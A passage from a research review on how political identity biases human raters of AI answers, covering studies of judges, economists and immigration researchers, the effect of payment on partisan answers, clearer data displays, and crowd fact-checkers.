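By the same reasoning, Kahan's theory could still be right even though its prediction failed. People don't need to be good with numbers to protect an identity. They can go with whatever answer feels right, which Maguire and colleagues distinguish from careful analysis, so the numerate and the less numerate could be equally biased from the same motive. Whether ability widens the gap is therefore a poor test of what causes it, and the experiment that randomly assigned people to Team Spain or Team Greece remains better evidence that identity plays a part.

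## Whether subject expertise and professional training protect judgment

A developer who asks for expert raters could mean people with general reasoning skill, subject knowledge or professional training. General reasoning skill makes people more accurate but doesn't reliably close the gap between political groups. Subject knowledge means knowing, for instance, what researchers have found about gun laws. Professional training means years of practice at one kind of judgment, with colleagues who point out mistakes. A judge who reads a lot about the climate may know the subject well but has no professional training in it, because no climate scientist has ever corrected their work.

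Knowledge and training usually come together, but they could affect political slant differently. Knowledge gives a rater more facts, including more reasons to reject an unwelcome answer, while training teaches people which details to look at and which to ignore. The best evidence that training helps comes from law, and the evidence from economics is much less encouraging. The studies in both fields tested professionals in surveys and research exercises, not raters of AI answers.

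### Judges and the public on the same legal problems

In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. All of them had to imagine they were the judge.

One problem concerned a law against leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers who were building a border fence and wanted the water for themselves. Who drinks the water doesn't affect whether a container is debris, so a participant whose verdict depends on it is relying on something other than the law.

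In the other problem, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning centre, warning it that a job applicant was on the opposing side of the abortion debate. The officer claimed not to know that a law forbade the leak. The centre supported abortion rights in one version of the problem and opposed abortion in the other.

The public's verdicts depended heavily on whether the defendants were aid workers or construction workers. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers but only 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. Lawyers with the same two outlooks hardly differed. Between 25% and 40% of each group ruled against the defendants in either version.

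The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, averaged over the two problems.

| Group | Shift towards the congenial verdict (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' result rules out a shift anywhere near the public's, but not a small one. Kahan and colleagues calculate that their data are 20 times more consistent with no shift among judges than with a 10-point shift, but only about three times more consistent with no shift than with a 5-point shift. The evidence for lawyers is weaker, because their margin of error reaches 16 points, more than the roughly ten-point gap that politics typically produces on news headlines. The law students could be as biased as the public or not biased at all.

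Judges and lawyers also mostly agreed on the answers. Clear majorities of both ruled that the officer had broken the law and that the water containers were not debris, whichever version they read. The public split roughly in half on three of the four versions.

The table compares different people, each tested once, so it can't establish that law school and work as a judge gradually remove bias. Perhaps less partisan people are more likely to stay in law or become judges. The gap between students and the public was also small enough to be due to chance.

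### How far the judges' resistance extends

Kahan and colleagues explain the result with a theory of professional judgment from Howard Margolis, who studied why experts and the public disagree about risk. On this theory, experts rely on recognising patterns as well as careful analysis. A doctor who hears a list of symptoms thinks of a few plausible diseases before ordering tests, and will order the wrong tests if they think of the wrong diseases. Experts learn these patterns from experience and correct them by reviewing their successes and failures.

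The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn had a similar idea about lawyers, which he called "situation sense". An experienced lawyer who reads the water problem recognises a familiar kind of dispute about how widely a word in a statute applies. The lawyer then looks for what usually settles such disputes and doesn't consider the migrants or the fence. A member of the public doesn't recognise this pattern, and so notices the politics of the case most.

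If this is right, the protection should disappear outside the expert's own field. The same judges also rated the risks of global warming, legal marijuana and other contested matters, and their values divided them substantially, as happened in every other group in the study. Judges score well above average on a standard reasoning test, but their values still divided them on climate change, so reasoning skill alone probably doesn't explain their agreement on the legal problems.

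The comparison between law and climate is not entirely fair, though. For the legal problems, the researchers changed an irrelevant detail and checked whether the verdict changed with it, but for climate change they only asked for opinions. Judges could disagree about the climate because they have read different things, and still assess new climate evidence fairly. This uncertainty makes little practical difference to a developer, because judges who disagree about the climate will probably also disagree in their ratings of climate answers, whatever the cause.

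Even within law, whether professional training protects judgment depends on the question. Kahan and colleagues describe an experiment by Redding and Reppucci in which judges and law students considered studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. The students' politics affected whether they would admit the studies as evidence in court, but the judges' politics did not. When judges considered whether the death penalty was constitutional, however, the weight they gave the studies varied with their existing opinions.

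Kahan and colleagues object that judges may legitimately bring moral views to a constitutional question, so the second result isn't proof of bias. That seems right. Still, the judges agreed across political lines when they had a technical rule to apply but not when the question called for values, and a developer who recruits lawyers should expect the same difference.

### Economists and the names attached to statements

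Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested whether economists judge a statement by its content. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries, about 92% of them academics with a doctorate, how much they agreed with 15 statements by scholars. The statements were the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied the names attached to them. Some economists saw a mainstream source, some saw a less mainstream and usually more left-wing one, and some saw no name. One pair of sources was the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and Sigmund Freud.

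Replacing the mainstream name lowered the economists' agreement by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and removing the name lowered it by 0.41 points. Yet 82% of them said afterwards that people should reject a claim only on the substance of the argument.

The effect of replacing the name depended on the economist's politics:

| Economist's own politics | Fall in agreement with a less mainstream name (standard deviations) | Fall with no name |
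|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Centre | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Right | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Far right | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Removing the name lowered agreement by a similar amount among economists of all political views, which suggests that they all defer to prominent colleagues. However, the researchers told the group that saw no names that these had been left out so that people would judge only the content. That instruction may have caused part of the fall by making them more critical. Replacing the name had seven times as much effect on the far right as on the far left, so economists were also reacting to what the name stood for.

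Subject expertise apparently didn't protect economists' judgment. In an earlier version of the paper, Javdani and Chang (2019) report that changing or removing the name affected economists who specialised in the relevant area about as much as those who did not. It also didn't change how confident the economists were in their answers, so a developer who relied on raters' confidence to find biased answers would have missed these.

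Javdani and Chang consider the objection that an economist who is unsure about a statement might reasonably give it more credit if a reliable colleague made it. They answer that if mainstream sources were more reliable, the extra credit readers give to statements with their names attached would not depend on the reader's politics.

The experiment shows that the economists, on average, fell short of the standard that 82% of them endorsed, and that the name beneath a statement mattered more to some political groups than to others. It doesn't prove that the economists were protecting an identity, because an economist who has good grounds for accepting mainstream theory also has grounds for doubting someone who regularly contradicts it.

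The statements were also unusually open to interpretation. Javdani and Chang chose complex ones, on topics such as fairness, globalisation and women in economics, because they thought narrow factual questions would be less likely to reveal ideology. Earlier work on narrower questions found more agreement. According to Javdani and Chang, Gordon and Dahl studied 51 economists at seven leading American departments and found strong consensus and no divide between liberals and conservatives. Van Gunten and colleagues reanalysed the same answers and found a consistent ideological pattern, but also agreement on many issues.

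### When experts can choose the analysis

An economist who reacts to a name may just be answering a survey quickly. Researchers who spend days analysing data have more opportunity to correct a first impression, but they also have more choices to make. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, looked for political influence on those choices. They reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams were given the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The organisers had first asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

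The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams tended to report that immigration increased support for welfare, while anti-immigration teams tended to report that it reduced support. The difference was equivalent to the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

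Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of this difference to combinations of five choices. For example, a team could measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number of people arriving each year. It could also combine the survey's questions about jobs, health and other programmes into one score or analyse them separately. Each of these options is defensible, so a team could get a result that suits its views without making an obvious error.

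However, the finding about ideology may not hold up. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but concluded that the result depends on how Borjas and Breznau coded the teams' disciplines. Borjas and Breznau's adjustment compares teams with a similar mix of disciplines, so a team that is alone in its category drops out of the estimate. Four teams dropped out, along with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl put them back, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

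Auspurg and Brüderl also ran 84 versions of the analysis, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Only the version that Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants gave a significant effect. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88% of them, at a looser standard of significance. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they call the claim of a coding error false and see no reason to correct their conclusions.

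The critics seem to have the better case. Before any adjustment, the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams were close together (0.014 and −0.019), and only nine teams counted as anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau describe their evidence as exploratory. The result depends on the treatment of four teams, so it isn't a sound basis for expecting politics to influence researchers in general.

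The range of the estimates matters more for rating, whoever wins this argument. Trained researchers with the same data and question reached opposite answers. If a chatbot states that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, one specialist could honestly mark the answer correct and another incorrect, each citing a respectable analysis. A developer can't simply ask which analysis is right, because researchers also disagree about which statistical models are justified, as Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) point out in *Reply to Auspurg*, part of a dispute over a different article.

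### Experts judging work in their own field

Raters usually judge other people's claims, which is closer to peer review than to data analysis. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments on this.

Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Its two versions differed only in whether they concluded that the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript significantly better when it reported higher well-being among the activists. Finseraas and colleagues asked Norwegian researchers to review an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups. The reviewers rated the same research design as better when the study reached a left-liberal conclusion.

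These reviewers were using their professional skills on material from their own field, and the conclusion still affected how they judged the method. Prior belief could explain some of this, since a surprising result is a reason to look harder for flaws. But lay people show the same pattern, and research training evidently didn't remove it.

In the immigration experiment, by contrast, reviewers rated the other teams' plans without seeing the results, so they couldn't mark a method down for the result it produced. They gave the lowest average scores to the plans of pro-immigration teams and the highest to those of moderate teams, with anti-immigration teams in between. Borjas and Breznau suggest that reviewers noticed unconventional designs that might produce extreme results. They also admit that reviewers may simply have preferred conventional designs, which aren't necessarily more accurate.

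### What separates law from economics

The simplest explanation for the difference is that lawyers share a method for deciding what is irrelevant. Every lawyer learns that a statute applies equally to people they like and people they dislike. Most economists, when asked, endorse a rule that the author of a statement doesn't matter, but they have no rule as firm as the lawyers' one. Social scientists share many statistical methods but have no rule for choosing one analysis of a messy dataset.

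Feedback is a plausible second cause. Lawyers lose cases and higher courts overturn judges, so both can learn what their colleagues will accept. Someone who makes a broad statement about globalisation may never find out whether it was wrong. But there is little evidence for this. If practice at making neutral decisions were the main protection, judges should have done clearly better than lawyers, but the difference was 8 points, with a margin of error of 19.

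The studies differ in their tasks as well as in the professions they tested. The judges' task included a detail that was irrelevant by design, while the name on an economic statement can be informative. Nobody has given judges and economists comparable tasks. The death-penalty experiment is therefore especially helpful, because the same judges looked at the same studies and only the question changed.

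### Shared knowledge or a shared lean

Specialists often disagree with lay raters on contested topics, and a developer could mistake this for political bias. In the water problem, 65% of the public ruled against the aid workers, while most judges and lawyers ruled in their favour. The experts disagreed with the public because they knew how to read a statute, not because they were soft on illegal immigration. Most of them ruled in favour of the construction workers too, and hierarchical and egalitarian lawyers gave similar answers.

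Agreement among specialists with different politics is good evidence of knowledge, but only if the profession contains enough people from each side. The immigration researchers included too few from one side. According to a City Journal article about the study, fewer than one in ten wanted stricter immigration laws, while half wanted them relaxed. If nearly everyone in a field leans the same way, its members will agree whether the cause is the evidence or their politics. Kahan and colleagues cite data suggesting that scientists are less divided over climate change than the public is, but the same difficulty applies there, because a sceptic can always reply that the scientists have the same politics.

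One answer to the sceptic is that experts contradict people on both sides of politics, which would be unlikely if their professions merely followed their own politics. Most academic economists reject a claim about tax cuts that is popular on the right and one about rent control that is popular on the left. The US National Academy of Sciences disagreed with many hierarchical individualists on climate change and with many egalitarian communitarians on nuclear waste.

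Another way to test for political bias is to change the political direction of the material and keep everything else the same, for example by swapping the aid workers for construction workers. This can reveal a lean that all the specialists share, which comparing left-leaning with right-leaning specialists can't, because a shared lean would change the whole group's verdict. The judges passed this test, but the Norwegian researchers failed a similar one.

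The same problem affects professional fact-checkers, who supply many of the reference labels for studies of headlines. Like lawyers, they follow an established procedure, but like researchers, they have to decide which sources and context matter. If two fact-checkers reach the same verdict, they probably used similar evidence and standards. Their agreement can't show that those standards are politically neutral, particularly if both work for organisations with a similar outlook, and it isn't evidence about how they chose which claims to check. Agreement between fact-checkers with opposing politics, on claims that neither selected, would be much stronger evidence of neutrality.

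### Which answers to give to a specialist

A developer should match the specialist to the specific claim in an answer, not to its general topic. If a chatbot states that a certain law requires a permit to carry a concealed handgun, a lawyer will probably judge the answer better than a lay rater would, and with less political slant. If it states that banning concealed handguns reduces crime, legal training offers no special protection against that slant. A criminologist will know the research, but the National Academy found it inconclusive, and a criminologist has a lot of freedom in deciding which studies to believe. The criminologist's main advantage is knowing that the evidence doesn't support a confident answer in either direction.

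Professional training seems more likely to protect specialists' judgment on vaccine safety. Epidemiologists have standard ways of checking whether a side effect is more common among vaccinated people, and these methods can usually expose a false claim about it. The human causes of global warming are a similar case. But none of these experiments tested doctors or climate scientists in this way, so extending the findings from lawyers to scientists is an inference. Kahan and colleagues make the same inference and say that a direct study of scientists would outweigh it.

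A degree in a relevant field is not enough to protect judgment. The law students had all finished at least a semester of legal training, and the study could not establish that they were less biased than the public. Most of the economists had doctorates, and changing the name attached to a statement still changed their average agreement with it. Wang and colleagues required raters of science questions to have a relevant degree. This is a sensible test of knowledge, but it does little to show whether a person has spent years judging that kind of claim and hearing from colleagues when they got it wrong.

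Answers that mix factual claims with value judgments need to be split before anyone rates them. An economist can say whether a chatbot has correctly reported who would pay more under a proposed tax. If the chatbot adds that the tax is fair, the economist's training gives their rating of that claim no extra authority, and a single mark for correctness would not show which claim they were rating.

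## How payment, instructions and task design change the ratings

A paid rater's friends never see the ratings, so fear of losing friends can't easily explain why the rater marks an unwelcome answer about handgun bans "incorrect". Several other possible explanations predict different results from one another when raters are paid for accuracy.

The political gap in ratings may arise because raters want to think well of their own side, as people did within minutes of joining Team Spain. If so, payment gives them a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, and the gap should shrink, but only as far as doing so changes their minds. The gap could also come from habit. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may guess that it is high because a Republican is president. Payment might make that person distrust the shortcut, but they still wouldn't know the right figure, and it should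 do little to change a belief they have held for years.

The rater may instead be marking the answer "incorrect" out of loyalty, while knowing or suspecting that it is right. Payment for accuracy should then close most of the gap, because the rater already has the knowledge and would lose money by supporting their side.

Experiments with payment can help separate what partisans believe from how they answer. Researchers have run them on survey respondents and crowd workers, but not on raters of AI answers.

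### Paying for correct answers

*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) used two nationally representative surveys of Americans, from 2004 and 2008. Each survey asked five factual questions about topics such as the unemployment rate and the share of people without health insurance, and limited response time to stop people looking up the answers. An error was congenial if it favored the respondent's party. George W. Bush was president during both surveys, so Republicans made congenial errors by understating economic problems and Democrats by overstating them.

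Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. When respondents could earn $1 or $2 for each correct answer, the gap was 6.1 points, slightly more than half as large. The share of correct answers rose from 32.3% to 36.5%.

The 2008 survey also tested an unpaid appeal. It told respondents, in red type, that it was really important to answer as accurately as they could, and that they would see their score at the end.

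| 2008 survey | No incentive | Appeal | $2 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial errors | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Uncongenial errors | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Gap between the two kinds of error (points) | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The appeal hardly changed how many answers were right, but it made respondents' mistakes less one-sided. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the threshold gap narrowed but respondents got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Prior and colleagues conclude that the appeal worked as well as money, but they used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant effect. Neither reduction in the 2008 survey would be significant by itself on the usual two-tailed test.

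Respondents who knew more about politics were more biased when they had no incentives. Incentives removed this association because they reduced bias among knowledgeable respondents but not among those who knew little. Some of the extra polarisation that surveys find in well-informed people may therefore exist only in their answers, not in their beliefs.

When the questions mentioned President Bush by name, bias rose slightly, and payment and the appeal had only about half as much effect, though both changes could be due to chance. Prompts to AI systems often name politicians, so a developer could easily test whether removing the names makes ratings less partisan.

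In two experiments reported in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Paying for "don't know" matters because people who have no idea of the answer otherwise lose nothing by picking the one that flatters their party. If a question has four options and a correct answer earns $1, a guess earns 25 cents on average, whichever option they pick. If "don't know" earns 40 cents, picking the flattering answer instead costs them 15 cents on average.

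Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gulf in factual beliefs between members of different parties may be "more illusory than ...". They also found that Americans often recognise how little they know, but raters cannot report this if their only choices are "correct" and "incorrect".

### Paying people to judge headlines

Judging headlines is closer to a rater's task than recalling statistics is. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 American survey respondents judged political headlines. Some respondents could earn up to $1 by matching fact-checkers' verdicts.

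In the first experiment, each respondent saw eight congenial and eight uncongenial headlines. Unpaid respondents accepted an average of 1.91 more congenial headlines than uncongenial ones, and paid respondents accepted 1.31 more, a reduction of 31%. Correct verdicts rose only from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. Most of the change came from uncongenial true headlines, which unpaid respondents accepted 38% of the time and paid respondents 52%.

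Payment made people more likely to believe true headlines that favored the other side. Across all four experiments, it had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, even those that favored their own side. If raters of AI answers behaved the same way, payment would mainly improve their ratings of answers that are true but unwelcome.

Rathje and colleagues report that payment closed about half of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals, but they compared paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Liberals also improved when paid, so a developer who pays both groups should expect the gap to narrow by less.

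In another experiment, some respondents earned money first for predicting which headlines their own party would like and then for judging accuracy. They accepted an average of 2.42 more true headlines than false ones, compared with 3.01 for respondents who earned money only for accuracy. A rating form that asks users which answer they prefer before asking whether it is true might also make them worse at telling true answers from false ones.

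The fourth experiment also tested a message without payment, which said that most people value accuracy and that sharing inaccurate content hurts a person's reputation. The message raised acceptance of uncongenial true headlines from 35% to 44%, while payment raised it to 49%. But the message did not significantly improve discernment or reduce partisan bias, and its estimated effects on both were slightly less than half those of payment. An instruction to be accurate therefore probably helps somewhat, but there is little evidence that it can replace payment.

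### How much of the gap is sincere

People can only deliberately give a wrong answer to support their side if they know or suspect the right one. The experiments in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* used claims that participants were unlikely to have seen before. The claims were based on 20 findings from academic journals, half of which the researchers reversed to make them false. In the first experiment, 350 crowd workers on MTurk received either a flat fee or a fee plus 10 cents for each correct verdict and minus 10 cents for each wrong one. The second experiment used the same two payment schemes with 402 participants on Prolific, but raised the 10 cents to $1.50.

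The formulas for d′ and c, applied to the average acceptance rates, give these values:

| | Discrimination ability d′ | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, flat fee | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| First experiment, 10 cents per verdict | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Second experiment, flat fee | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Second experiment, $1.50 per verdict | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Payment improved discrimination and narrowed the threshold gap in both experiments, but at least two-thirds of the gap remained. Raising the payment 15-fold did not narrow it further. Some people might give up 10 cents to cheer for their side, but far fewer would give up $1.50 twenty times. Even at the higher payment, whether a claim suited participants' politics affected their judgments more than whether it was true.

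A third experiment, with 592 participants, tested whether people were using their politics to settle cases where they had no real opinion. Calling a claim false always paid nothing. In the strictest version, calling a true claim true earned 50 cents and calling a false claim true cost $1.50, so calling a claim true was worthwhile only for participants who were more than 75% sure of it. If partisans were just breaking ties, this should have removed most of the partisan gap, but the gap fell by 39% on true claims and 44% on false ones. The researchers infer that many participants were confident in their partisan verdicts. Some may also have failed to work out what the payments implied.

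Payment removed nearly half of the gap on economic statistics, about 30% on headlines, and 22% to 34% in the first two experiments on unfamiliar claims. This order makes sense if part of the gap is cheering, because people are most likely to know the truth about facts often in the news.

Cheering for one's own side explains only part of the gap that payment removes. Rathje and colleagues found that paid respondents spent slightly longer on each headline, so some of them probably changed their minds by thinking harder. Others may have reported what they expected fact-checkers or academics to say, in which case their real beliefs are further apart than their paid answers suggest.

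Most of what survives payment is probably sincere, but that doesn't show whether identity or prior beliefs caused it.

Professional raters already have reasons to be accurate, so they may behave more like the paid participants than the unpaid ones. If those reasons reduce the average shift of 0.29 that Sultan and colleagues measured on headlines by 30%, about 0.20 would remain.

### When payment can't supply the skill

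Money should help less when people don't know how to find the answer. In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) gave 3,050 American survey respondents a table like the one in Kahan's gun-control experiment, but about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases. Two-thirds knew before seeing the table that a correct answer would earn $1.

About 42% of respondents read the table correctly whether or not they could earn the dollar, which is worse than guessing. The effect of payment on the political gap is less clear:

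| Respondents | Gap without payment (points) | Gap with payment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 4 | −1 |
| More numerate | 15 | 9 |

Both gaps shrank by about the same amount, but the overall effect of payment on the gap was not statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, payment reduced bias among conservatives and increased it by 15 points among the more numerate liberals. The political gap also depended on question order, appearing only when respondents took the numeracy test after reading the table. These uneven results are a poor basis for predicting how payment would affect ratings of statistical claims.

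Khanna and Sood (2018), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, announced the payment after respondents had seen a table of data, so it could affect what they reported but not how carefully they had first read the table. Some unpaid respondents gave answers that fit their views even though they had the correct information. Chung and colleagues describe the effect of payment as mixed, because it reduced bias among opponents of carrying concealed guns but not among supporters.

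Khanna and Sood also report that when payment reduced bias in how respondents reported data, bias reappeared in how they judged the study. Respondents who were paid for accuracy and had to report unwelcome data then rated the study less credible. With payment, respondents rated a congenial study 0.42 points more credible than an uncongenial one, compared with 0.08 points without payment. The difference between those two figures could easily be chance, but the possibility is a problem for rating forms with several questions. A rater who earns a bonus for accurate correctness scores could mark an unwelcome answer correct and then call it unhelpful, and a reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings would still learn the bias.

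### Payment requires an answer key

A developer can pay raters for accuracy only if someone has already decided which verdicts are accurate. That is easy to decide for claims about the unemployment rate. But the evidence on how handgun bans affect crime is inconclusive, so a developer who pays raters to match a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on that topic is paying them to agree with one side of an open dispute.

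If the reference label is wrong, payment will push raters from both parties towards the same mistake, and the narrower gap between them will look like an improvement. A label can be wrong because the published finding behind it has gone out of date. One of the 20 claims about research reported a decline in undocumented migrants, which had been true some years earlier but no longer was, so a participant who had followed the news could have lost money for answering correctly.

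Rathje and colleagues considered whether their respondents had just guessed what fact-checkers believed. They argued against this because few respondents admitted to doing so and because the unpaid accuracy message had similar but smaller effects. The second argument is weak for partisan bias, which the message did not significantly reduce.

Developers could instead mix in questions with settled answers and pay bonuses only on those, without telling raters which ones count. Raters would then have a reason to be careful on every question. This fails if they can recognise the settled questions, and care on settled questions has not yet been shown to carry over to disputed ones.

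### Making the evidence easier to read

Since many people fail the data-table task even when paid, another option is to calculate the proportions for them. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 American crowd workers data about gun control or a skin cream. Half first saw the usual table. The others first saw two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients, with the share that improved in green and the share that got worse in red.

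The lines raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, a relative increase of about 30%. Yu and Opfer's abstract reports 75% greater accuracy, but that figure is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. The lines helped as much with the skin cream as with gun control. Participants' politics influenced how they read the gun data, and the lines did not significantly reduce that influence, although the estimated effect was in that direction.

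Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed people the same table twice, with help the second time. The political version concerned whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for Islamic extremism. In the first experiment, 974 British survey respondents received an explanation of how to calculate the answer, and their bias fell only slightly. In the second, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias fell substantially. Participants saw the table twice in both experiments, so a second look alone can't explain why the percentages worked better.

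The contrast fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. People who have to do the calculation can reach a wrong answer they prefer by stopping early or dividing by the wrong total, but they can do little to justify that answer if they read that crime rose in 75% of cities with a ban and 84% of cities without one.

Gustafsson and colleagues describe two earlier studies that reduced bias by different amounts. Baker and colleagues kept the table but chose numbers with a more obvious pattern, which made people more accurate but only slightly less biased. Dieckmann and colleagues showed people a forecast that a concealed-carry law would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights tended to think the higher numbers were more likely than opponents did. When a graphic showed that the middle of the range was the most likely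 outcome, this bias fell substantially but did not disappear.

Simpler displays therefore seem to narrow the gap when readers no longer have to take the disputed step themselves, but someone else must then take it. An assistant who summarizes the research on handgun bans has to choose which studies to include and which comparison to show, and the rater's verdict will depend on those choices. This is a minor drawback when the claim is about a single published figure, but when the literature is messy, a simpler display may only move the bias to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see.

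### Sources, model names and single claims

An obvious change to the rating form is to require raters to cite a source for each verdict, but no published study seems to have tested whether this helps them tell correct answers from incorrect ones or narrows the political gap. It should discourage raters from rejecting an answer without any grounds. On gun laws, though, a rater can find a study to support either verdict, and Khanna and Sood's result suggests that the bias might then affect which sources the rater considers credible.

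Experiments have found mixed effects of hiding a headline's publisher on how well people tell true headlines from false ones. Rathje and colleagues removed the publishers' names in one experiment and found about the same partisan bias with and without them. Removing the names also didn't significantly change how well payment worked, but their sample was too small to rule out a change.

Hiding the AI model's name has a better rationale, because survey respondents from the two parties reacted differently to fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. But that experiment measured reactions to fact-checks, and didn't test whether hiding the name helps raters tell true answers from false ones or narrows the gap in their thresholds.

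Rating claims one at a time also appears to be untested for either outcome. *VISTA* had students judge single claims but did not compare the students by politics. There is a statistical reason to expect some benefit. The hypothetical rater accepts 77% of true congenial statements and 67% of true uncongenial ones. Suppose an answer contains three true claims, and the rater marks it correct only after accepting all three. If the three judgments are independent, the rater will pass 46% of congenial answers and 30% of uncongenial ones, so the gap grows from 10 points per claim to 16 points per answer. A developer who collects a verdict on each claim and averages the verdicts keeps the gap at 10 points, and can also see which claim the raters disagreed about.

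## What studies of crowd fact-checkers and raters of AI answers have found

Most of the evidence so far comes from survey respondents who judged headlines or data tables. Two other groups have done work closer to a rater's. Paid crowd workers have checked politicians' statements, looking up evidence as they went, which is much the same task as a rater's but on different material. People whose political views were known have judged answers, news items and fact-checks written by AI systems, but researchers did not ask most of them whether the text was correct.

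### Crowd workers checking politicians' statements

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) paid about 600 American workers on MTurk to judge 180 statements by politicians. The reference labels came from professional fact-checkers, with PolitiFact covering 120 American statements made between 2007 and 2015 and RMIT ABC Fact Check covering 60 Australian ones. A typical American example was Rick Scott's claim that Florida leads the nation in access to free prekindergarten, which PolitiFact rated mostly true.

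Each worker judged six American statements, three Australian ones, and two test statements that were obviously true or obviously false. Workers saw the speaker's name and the year, and had to give a web address as evidence for every verdict. Their search engine hid the pages containing the fact-checkers' own verdicts. Each worker used a three-level scale, a six-level scale, or a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, which gave 5,400 judgments.

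The workers barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.07 and 0.13 on every scale, compared with 0.83 for the linguistics students in *VISTA*, who had reference documents.

Roitero and colleagues recorded the workers' politics in four ways and compared how well each political group told true statements from false ones. They calculated each worker's discernment score by taking how highly the worker rated true statements, relative to other workers, and subtracting the same figure for false statements.

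| Groups compared | Difference in discernment |
|---|---|
| Liberals against conservatives | 0.45 in favour of liberals (p = 0.03) |
| Opponents against supporters of a wall on the Mexican border | 0.55 in favour of opponents (p = 0.002) |
| Stated party | Not significant (p = 0.32) |
| Supporters against opponents of stronger environmental regulation | Not significant |

The gap between liberals and conservatives is about a third of a standard deviation, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.88, so it could be tiny. It favors liberals, in line with the Democratic advantage that Sultan and colleagues found on headlines. Roitero and colleagues interpret the wall question as a measure of workers' implicit politics, which they think predicts judgment quality better than the party workers name.

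Equal discernment among Democratic and Republican workers doesn't rule out partisan bias. Suppose every worker is like the invented rater, who accepts congenial statements about ten percentage points more often than uncongenial ones. If a set has equal numbers of true and false statements from each party, a worker of either party will accept 72% of the true ones and 28% of the false ones. Democrats and Republicans will then get identical discernment scores, even though every worker favours their own side.

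Roitero and colleagues balanced their statements by party and by label, so their test could easily miss this kind of partisan bias. To find it, they would have to compare how each group of workers rated each party's politicians, and they don't report that comparison.

*Crowdsourcing truthfulness* (La Barbera, Roitero and colleagues, 2020), by several of the same researchers, did find such a bias, with a clear effect of workers' political background. These paid fact-checkers tended to trust content that fitted their own beliefs, even when experts had marked it as false. The headline studies found the same pattern.

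### Why the crowd results look weaker

The difference between discernment and bias explains much of the apparent conflict with the headline studies. The rest may come from the study's size, the people who signed up, the statements used, or the search for evidence.

Even as a test of discernment, the party comparison was not very sensitive, and Roitero and colleagues report no power analysis. About 47% of the workers leaned Democratic and 22.5% Republican, or roughly 284 and 135 people. A direct comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap between liberals and conservatives was only about that large, so the study could have missed a party gap of the same size.

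The individual discernment scores were also noisy. On average, a worker saw just one American statement with each of PolitiFact's six labels, so each score was based on only four or five statements that were clearly true or clearly false, and one unlucky guess could change it a lot.

The sample included few conservatives. Only 5.7% of the workers called themselves very conservative, and only 11% (fewer than 70 people) opposed stronger environmental regulation, so the null result on environmental views is weak evidence that those views had no effect. More than half of the people who started the job abandoned it, and only 25% to 35% finished and passed the quality checks. If those who quit were the least willing to look things up, those who remained would be more careful than ordinary survey respondents.

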